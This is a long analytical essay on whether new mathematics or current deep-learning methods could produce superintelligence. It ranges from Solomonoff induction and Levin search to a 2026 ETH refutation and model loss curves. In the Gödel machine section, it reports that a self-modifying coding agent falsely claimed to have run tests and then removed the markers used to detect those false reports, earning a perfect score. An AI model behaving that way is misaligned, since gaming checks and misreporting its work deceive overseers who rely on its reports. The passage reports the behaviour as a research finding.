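Accelerated Understanding's system is an AI that models the physical world. Its neural operators take a whole field, such as the temperature at every point in a room, and predict another, such as the temperatures a minute later. AsiaOne reports the company's claim that the system handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what leading language models usually take. This comparison makes the system sound more impressive than it should, because a cube of points with about 17,100 along each side already contains five trillion values, and neighbouring points in air or metal usually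 have similar values, unlike neighbouring words. The figure also doesn't measure how accurate the system's predictions are.

Anima Anandkumar, a co-founder, contrasts her "nature-centric view" of intelligence with one that centres on language and people. Her system may become very good at forecasting weather or finding oil without being able to plan a project or write a program. It may contribute to superintelligence indirectly. The company wants to use it in chip design to choose materials and control temperatures, and better chips would help every approach that runs on them.

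## The view that new mathematics would be enough

On this view, superintelligence would come from a new theorem or algorithm that let ordinary computers learn or reason far better than they do now. It would require no new physics and perhaps no new hardware. Mathematicians have already defined an ideal learner and found a search method that no other method can beat by more than a constant factor. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and the search method would take far longer than the age of the universe to find anything interesting.

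### The ideal learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, into a formula. He treated every computer program that reproduces the data so far as a possible explanation of them, and gave shorter programs more weight:

M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

x is the data so far, and length(p) is the program's length in bits. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction compares M for the data followed by 0 with M for the data followed by 1. Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs reproduce them. A 20-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 99.9%. If a 1 comes anyway, the shorter program drops out and the longer one takes over.

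If a program of K bits describes the source of the data, this predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source from the start by at most about K bits, however long the data go on. Loss here is the quantity developers measure in pretraining. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess loss over a million predictions averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

No computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but nobody can tell how far off it still is.

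In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions to Solomonoff's theory of prediction to get AIXI, the ideal agent. For each action, AIXI takes every program that fits its past observations and rewards, calculates the future reward under that program, and averages the results using Solomonoff's weights. Suppose a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program both fit, so the shorter one has four times the weight. The shorter one predicts a reward of 5 for action A and 6 for action B, and the longer one predicts 20 and 0. The average is 8 for A and 4.8 for B, so AIXI chooses A even though the likelier program predicts a higher reward for B.

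Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, treat agents of this kind as the endpoint of machine intelligence. But which agent counts as ideal depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because a program's length differs from one language to another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can ruin AIXI. The agent can give so much weight to the idea that any departure from a fixed routine leads to permanent misery that it never tries anything else.

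### Optimal search and what it costs

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of L bits a fraction 2^−L of the computer's time, and checks every answer they produce. If some L-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search will find one within about 2^L × t steps. The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant.

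The constant is the difficulty. A fast supercomputer does about 10^18 operations a second. Even if each program needed only one step, the search would take this long:

| Length of the program to find | Steps | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 10^18 | About a second |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | 10^301 | 10^275 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters, about one sentence of text, while even a compact program for training a small LLM takes several thousand characters. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had taken 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tried every program up to about 384 bits long.

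In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm that avoids multiplying by 2^L. It starts from an exact definition of the problem, such as a slow program that certainly solves it. Part of the computer's time goes into searching through all possible proofs for ones that show that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time. Another part works out which of those programs has the best time limit for the input at hand, and the rest goes into running that program. The total is at most

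5 × t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

where t is the proven time limit of any such program, and d and c are constants that depend on the program but not on the input. On large enough inputs, this is within a factor of about five of the fastest program with a proof and an easily calculated time limit. But c includes the time needed to find the proof, which is again about 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. A proof that a useful program is correct could easily take thousands of bits.

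Someone could therefore truthfully announce a provably optimal method for solving any well-defined problem, and it would be of no practical use.

### What a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would do

Levin search is slow because it tries programs blindly. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would be a way round that.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. The usual example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, as complexity theorist Lance Fortnow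 recalls in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions.

As early as 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions if it could find a proof of length n in about n or n^2 steps, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts.

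A fast algorithm for NP would also transform learning. The question of whether any program of at most 1,000 bits prints a given set of data within a million steps is in NP, because anyone who has such a program can demonstrate it by running it. A computer with the algorithm could first find the shortest length for which the answer is yes. It could then build the program one bit at a time, asking whether a program of that length begins with 0, fixing the first bit accordingly, and going on to the next. This would take one or two thousand questions instead of 2^1000 attempts. The limit on running time also removes Solomonoff's difficulty with programs that never finish.

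A short explanation is also likely to hold for new data. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a version of Occam's razor for learning. If an L-bit program gives the right answer on m examples drawn independently, then with 99% confidence its error rate on further examples is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln 100) / m

For 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, that is 698 / 100,000, or 0.7%. Real data rarely fit a short program perfectly, so a learner has to settle for doing almost as well as the best rule available. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out a proof that computers could do this too, for a broad class of data, if NP problems were easy on average, which is a weaker condition than P = NP.

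In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues base a test for superintelligence on this link between compression and prediction. One task was to predict the last digit of binary sequences with a simple underlying rule. The best of three neural networks built for forecasting was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that further progress needs symbolic methods. The link by itself doesn't support that conclusion, because pretraining is already a form of compression. If a network gives a token probability p, a computer can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ p bits. The general-purpose models they tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

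P = NP may be less useful for computing than it once would have been. Fortnow predicted in 2022 that AI would bring most of the benefits of P = NP without destroying cryptography, and he now thinks this is happening faster than he imagined. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do. One plausible answer is to build a machine that learns from far less data than LLMs, which still need much more text than people do. But that machine would not choose its own goals or collect its own data.

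### Why a proof that P = NP might change little

A proof that P = NP would show that the number of steps needed to solve any problem in NP grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, but the exponent and the constant factor could both be enormous.

| Steps needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n (trying everything) | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| n^3 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| n^100 | 10^200 | 10^300 |
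| 2^1000 × n^3 | 10^307 | 10^310 |

An algorithm can count as fast by the definition of P and still be too slow to use. One that took n^3 steps would be usable, but one that took n^100 steps wouldn't beat a brute-force search of 2^n steps until n reached about 996, and by then both would take too long to run.

If P = NP, computer scientists already have a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the 50-year-old Levin search. Some fixed program would solve 3-SAT quickly, and Levin search would find a solution, wherever one exists, in at most a constant multiple of that program's running time. A proof that P = NP would show that Levin search is fast in theory, but the constant would still be impractically large.

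Problems that are hard in theory can also be solvable in practice. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not slow them down. They guess values until they hit a contradiction, work out which guesses caused it, and add a new condition that prevents the same mistake. They do well because problems from chip design or scheduling have structure that the worst cases lack.

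P versus NP is still open, but most experts expect that P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem without finding one, and such an algorithm would also give fast solutions to every other problem in NP. He finds the second more convincing, though neither is a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He raised it from 95% after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on the same day in November. The theorem shows that formulas built from addition and multiplication, even ones that reuse intermediate results, cannot efficiently compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. This mathematical breakthrough establishes a limit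 on what computers can do and gives them no new ability.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report talk of results too dangerous to publish and warn that a solution to P versus NP would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. But a proof that P ≠ NP would break no codes, and a proof that P = NP would break them only if it came with an algorithm that real computers could run.

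### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A stronger belief about hardness has already turned out to be wrong. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs with n variables. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms might reduce c, but never to zero.

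Genewein and colleagues cite "candidate refutations" of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by OpenAI and Anthropic. These have held up, so ETH is false. The companies announced them on 26 October 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that models at both companies found their algorithms on 16 October, and that Anthropic's did so without human input. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) attributes the result to an internal research version of Claude. Both companies' refutations have passed verification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The version of OpenAI's algorithm that was verified is slightly slower than the one in its paper, but fast enough to refute ETH. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation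 of ETH* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. There are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Of the eight possible settings, five obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a computer can't count the solutions for each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore adds an adjustable number, T, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the problem splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also calculates the slope, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get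 the true count, 5. With thousands of switches the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the computation goes into calculating its slopes.

The new algorithms need roughly this many steps:

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

C is a constant that neither theorem specifies. Using natural logarithms, the exponent is 0.71 × C × n for a million variables and 0.36 × C × n for 10^100 variables. The multiplier of n approaches zero as n grows, which refutes ETH, but very slowly. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the formula would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 variables. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for problems with a limited number of conditions per variable, it guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and conditions, written in binary, is more than a billion digits long. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation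 of ETH*, Szeider examined the algorithm rather than the guarantee and found that it tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

Fortnow says such an algorithm will never beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use. He also says it brings nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected to each other. Some simpler network problems, such as finding the largest set of points with no links between them, get faster algorithms in theory.

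By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger, usually to show that no algorithm for some problem can be much faster than the known ones. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of these results using a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out algorithms that take only about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not close to being that fast, so many of the old limits remain almost unchanged.

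The refutation of ETH matters for AI mostly as a warning about confidence, because experts had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years. Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. That seems about right, since the result leaves P versus NP open and doesn't speed up any computation that anyone could carry out.

### Looking for a mathematical basis for AI

Other researchers are looking for mathematics that would help to design or understand learning machines directly.

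Symbolica, a start-up that raised over $30 million in 2024, began with category theory. This branch of mathematics describes things by how they can be transformed and combined, without looking inside them. Neural network designers already use a simpler version of the idea. A cat is still a cat if it moves across a picture, so they build image networks that apply the same detector everywhere. Such networks need fewer examples because they don't have to learn this symmetry. Moving a picture is reversible, but many computations are not. For example, you can't tell from the sum 7 whether it came from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. In 2024 Bruno Gavranović, then at Symbolica, and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere used category theory to cover such cases too. Given the rule for building a list one item at a time, their framework yields the familiar design of a network that reads a list in the same way,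 and it can similarly derive a network for trees from the rule for building a branching tree.

The framework organises known designs elegantly, but no design derived from it has displaced the transformer. Agentica, the product Symbolica released in 2025, helps existing LLMs write and run code.

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses an old puzzle: why do networks with huge numbers of parameters not simply memorise their training data? Statisticians traditionally penalise a model for each parameter. With n examples, they score it by roughly

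n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

Lower is better, and λ is traditionally half the number of parameters. Watanabe proved that λ can be much smaller for neural networks, because many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. For example, a model that predicts y = a × b × x has two parameters, so its traditional λ is 1. But only the product a × b matters. If the true product is zero, either a or b can take any value as long as the other is zero. Watanabe's λ is then 1/2, as if the model had one parameter.

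Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, and their collaborators have estimated a local version of λ while small transformers were training. They found that a small language model learns in distinct stages. It picks up common pairs of words first, then longer phrases, and later the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This work may eventually help developers notice when a model acquires a dangerous ability. So far the theory has provided better tools for studying deep learning, but it has not replaced deep learning.

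Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, was a much more ambitious proposal. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a description in formal logic of its own code, hardware, goal and surroundings. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that making a particular change now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change. Schmidhuber proved that every such change is the best available by the machine's own standard, because the machine's proof already accounts for the alternative of waiting for something better.

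Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, so the machine's search for proofs looks less hopeless than it did in 2003. But a proof has to start from assumptions, and nobody can write down exact assumptions about how customers, patients or the internet will respond to a change in a program.

Later systems based on the Gödel machine test changes to their own code instead of proving that the changes will help. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, an LLM-based coding agent edits its own program. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better file-editing tools and a step that compares several attempted solutions.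 The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group that includes Schmidhuber, selects versions by how well their descendants perform, because an agent that is good at improving itself may have only a mediocre score on the tasks.

These systems work, but they lack the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive. When Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop falsely reporting that it had run tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false reports. A proof about the real goal would have ruled this out. The system also changed only the program around the LLM, not the LLM's connection strengths.

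### A proof that learning cannot work?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published a mathematical argument that nobody can create human-like AI by training on examples of human behaviour. If they are right, neither today's deep learning nor LeCun's alternative will produce human-like AI, and a new theorem about learning won't help.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has unlimited access to good data about what people do in different situations, and any learning method she likes. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves as people might. They set the bar very low. The program only has to be appropriate slightly more often than random behaviour would be, and they assume that a suitable program exists. Their proof then has three steps:

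1. Take a problem that other researchers have shown to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In this one, the task is to tell whether some small program fits a set of data perfectly or no small program does better than chance.
2. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method that worked for every possible source of data, she could apply it to this problem. It would produce a program that beats chance whenever one exists, and she could test the result.
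3. She could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly with the help of random numbers, which almost all computer scientists think impossible.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible source, including sources designed to be as hard as possible, but human behaviour is one particular source. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that data of that kind are hard. They would also have to account for the biases of actual learning methods, which suit some kinds of data much better than others.

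Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive. The argument he criticizes would apply equally to a network that learns to tell cats from dogs, if one ignored what pictures of cats and dogs are like. LLMs are also direct evidence against it. They predict what people write far better than chance, so human text cannot be a source for which predicting even slightly better than chance is infeasible. Some other part of human ability may still be hard to learn from examples, but van Rooij and her co-authors have not identified one.

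### From a better theory to a better machine

Mathematics has sometimes changed what computers can do almost at once. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a million measurements, it cut the work from about 10^12 steps to about 2 × 10^7, a factor of 50,000. Engineers could use it on the computers they already had.

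Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network, has a less encouraging history. The ordinary method needs about n^3 steps for tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that 7 multiplications can replace 8, which reduces the exponent to 2.81, and programmers sometimes use his method for large tables. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the exponent to 2.376. Their algorithm would be about 300 times faster than the ordinary method for tables with 10,000 rows if the constant factors were equal, but its constant factor is so large that nobody uses it.

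A faster exact method for multiplying matrices would make training cheaper without changing the result. A theorem that leads to superintelligence would have to improve what a machine learns, at a size computers can handle and with the data available. Deep learning met those conditions before anyone could explain why. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units, but their proofs gave no reason to expect gradient descent to find the right connection strengths. Developers trained networks, measured the results, and learned that gradient descent usually finds good ones.

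## Whether today's methods are near a ceiling

Measurement is also the best way to tell whether deep learning is about to stop improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on one fixed sample of its own code. Developers rarely share such figures.

People had argued about this since early 2025, when GPT-4.5 disappointed many users despite the extra computing power used to train it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes how they began to ask whether pretraining was a dead end. So many improved models had appeared since GPT-4 that it was hard to see what the extra pretraining alone had added.

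### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI keeps this code out of its training data. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, explains in an account of GPT-4.5 that public tests have become unreliable because their questions, or close variants, appear in the web text that models train on.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss uses natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

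| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI also plotted. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and just under one at the second. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

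So pretraining had not hit a ceiling in 2025. How much room is left depends on the loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this code, which outsiders don't know. The next table shows three guesses at that loss. Its last column uses the 2022 scaling law, which researchers fitted to ordinary text, so the estimates there are rough.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss of GPT-4 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in computing power that would give this drop |
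|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 270 times |

If the lowest estimate of the floor is right, three quarters of GPT-4's reducible loss remains, but if the highest is right, less than half remains and a ceiling would be fairly close. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, so he must believe the floor is lower than that.

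### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI may have found a new training method. If so, the method still trains a network to predict the next token, since that is what the loss measures. A "new method" could be anything from a better mixture of training text to a different way of adjusting the network's connection strengths, and most of these would be improvements to deep learning.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, offers a less exciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas it had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power that it had previously been unable to use. Outsiders think a very large training run takes three or four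 months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

The losses fit this story well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they are almost three years apart. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, several of the 13 points measure nearly the same base model, and the line before 2026 was bound to look flat. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 falls by 0.05 to 0.06 a year. Losses fell more slowly than that from 2023 to 2025, then fell faster in 2026 and made up the difference. Two end points are weak evidence for a long-run trend, but they show that the sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slow years before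 2026.

More computing power could also explain part of the drop. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see training computation there instead. Anthropic's experience suggests that computing power need not be the main cause. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which is less than five times GPT-4's total. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that progress at Anthropic sped up about twofold without faster growth in training computation. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the speedup, though Anthropic made METR black out much of the evidence.

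Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold 10% more characters on average, an equally good model would have about 10% more loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.82 would then look like no improvement. The tokenizer change could have flattened the curve in 2024, but it can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again or corrected for it differently.

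OpenAI could settle most of this with figures it probably already has:

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| New training method | Loss of the old and new methods with equal computing power and the same data |
| Repaired pretraining and saved-up research | Loss of the next few models, which should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up |
| More computing power | Loss plotted against training computation, where the new models should lie on the old curve |
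| Measurement artefact | Loss per character on a larger and more varied sample |

Until then, the catch-up explanation seems the most likely, since it needs no undisclosed discovery and matches what OpenAI's own staff have said.

### Better models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's hardly moved.

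Kaplan's best evidence compares models with nearly equal losses. He uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149, although their losses differ by only about 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

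This supports the view that today's methods will be enough, because it gives developers a second way to improve models when pretraining is stuck. It also means that a ceiling on loss doesn't imply a ceiling on ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much the second route contributes, using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, the Epoch score rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' models.

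The index sped up earlier than the loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves for each of four measures of ability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three, beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. Progress jumped once with those models, then continued two to three times as fast as before. All three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

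In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's about twice as fast in late 2025. In the frontier as a whole, these look like a single acceleration. If the gap arose because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, each company has had one boost from it, and there is no reason to expect another every year.

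But the index doesn't bend in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to drop. METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that has had less review than their reports. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the intermediate steps they write before answering. Suppose that in 2025 better use of output added 10 points to the index and better prediction added 1, and that in 2026 better use of output added 5 and better prediction added 6. The index would rise by 11 points in both years, even though prediction improved six times as fast in 2026. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that benchmark designers react to what the latest models can do, which may push an index like this towards a straight line however fast the models improve.

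### Whether the gains come from data

Human text is limited, so it matters whether lower loss comes from better text or from better use of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as having 12 times the computing power, and the same move in recipes helped as much as having 3.7 times. Together, these gains equal a factor of about 44 in six years, or slightly less than doubling every year.

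If large models resemble these small ones, pretraining could stall once developers run out of ways to find and filter text. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think this is happening. They did not test training on model-written text, which developers now use widely. They also warn that careful filtering may help a small model more than a large one, which has the capacity to learn from almost anything. The main benefit of many new recipes is to keep very large training runs from failing, and their experiments could not capture this because their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about one two-millionth of GPT-4's total.

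The drop in OpenAI's model losses fits the idea that further gains from data were still possible, but OpenAI has not said how much of the drop came from data.

### The mathematics of 2026

Sutton says LLMs mimic people, and Byrnes says they have no obvious way to go beyond what people already know. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because the training text contains no answer to copy.

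In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well. Most points in a large grid have 4 others at a distance of 1 but 12 at a distance of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so shrinking the grid until five steps make one unit gives about 6n pairs instead of 2n. Bigger grids with better-chosen distances give slightly more pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong with arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n^(1+d), where d is a fixed number above zero. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model replaced the numbers behind the grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Mathematicians already knew these tools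 but had not managed to beat the grid with them.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For instance, under the hypothesis, a standard formula gives the number of primes below 10^20, roughly 2.2 × 10^18, to within about one part in 100 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He guided the approach until, as he said in a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

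The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions says that any shape that can be stretched continuously into a four-dimensional sphere can also be stretched into one smoothly, without creating a crease. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres for which no smooth stretching exists. The main result is proved in Lean.

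People chose all three problems, supplied the mathematics the models had learned, and in Alpöge's case steered much of the work. Even so, the results were new, so the claim that LLMs can't go beyond their data is false if it means they can't discover anything people don't know. The results don't refute the weaker claim that LLMs only recombine concepts people have invented. The unit distance proof fits that description, but so does much good human mathematics. It is too early to tell whether the other two results do, because Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before but doesn't show which ideas are new, and topologists have had only days to study the exotic spheres.

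Sutton could also reply that he had always allowed for mathematics as a special case, since models can learn it from checkable problems and not only by imitation. That reply is fair, but his objection then applies only to text prediction on its own, which the leading companies no longer rely on.

Byrnes had compared the missing core of intelligence to an undiscovered proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to explain how it could exist even though thousands of able people had failed to find it. He was right on that narrow point, since a proof existed all along and 167 years of failure were no evidence against it. But the rest of the comparison now weakens his case, because an LLM, the kind of system he considers a dead end, did a large part of the work of finding the proof. The proof also doesn't look like a simple trick that everyone had overlooked. It takes up 76,000 lines, which is long even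 allowing for formal proofs being much longer than ordinary ones.

His example was also a lucky choice, because the mathematicians who spent 80 years trying to prove Erdős's conjecture were looking for a proof that did not exist. A computer can also check every step of a proof, whereas testing an idea for a new learning method means training a system and seeing how good it becomes, perhaps at great expense. Success in mathematics therefore makes it more plausible that LLMs could discover a method that replaces them, but it doesn't show that they are close to doing so.

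### What models still do badly

An LLM's connection strengths stay fixed after training, so it can keep new experience only as text to reread. Leading models can take in about a million tokens at once, or some 750,000 words. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day would reach that total in 25 days. An AI employee in its second month would therefore have to rely on notes about the first, as if it had read about the job instead of learning it. Critics of LLMs mention this lack of continual learning, or learning on the job, more often than any other weakness, and lower loss and better proofs don't remove it.

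Learning from few examples is harder to measure. The closest measure may be Epoch AI's fourth, WeirdML, in which a model gets an unusual machine-learning problem, no outside tools, and only five attempts to submit working code. It was the only measure that showed no acceleration by April 2026. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at tasks with such tight limits, but cautions that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

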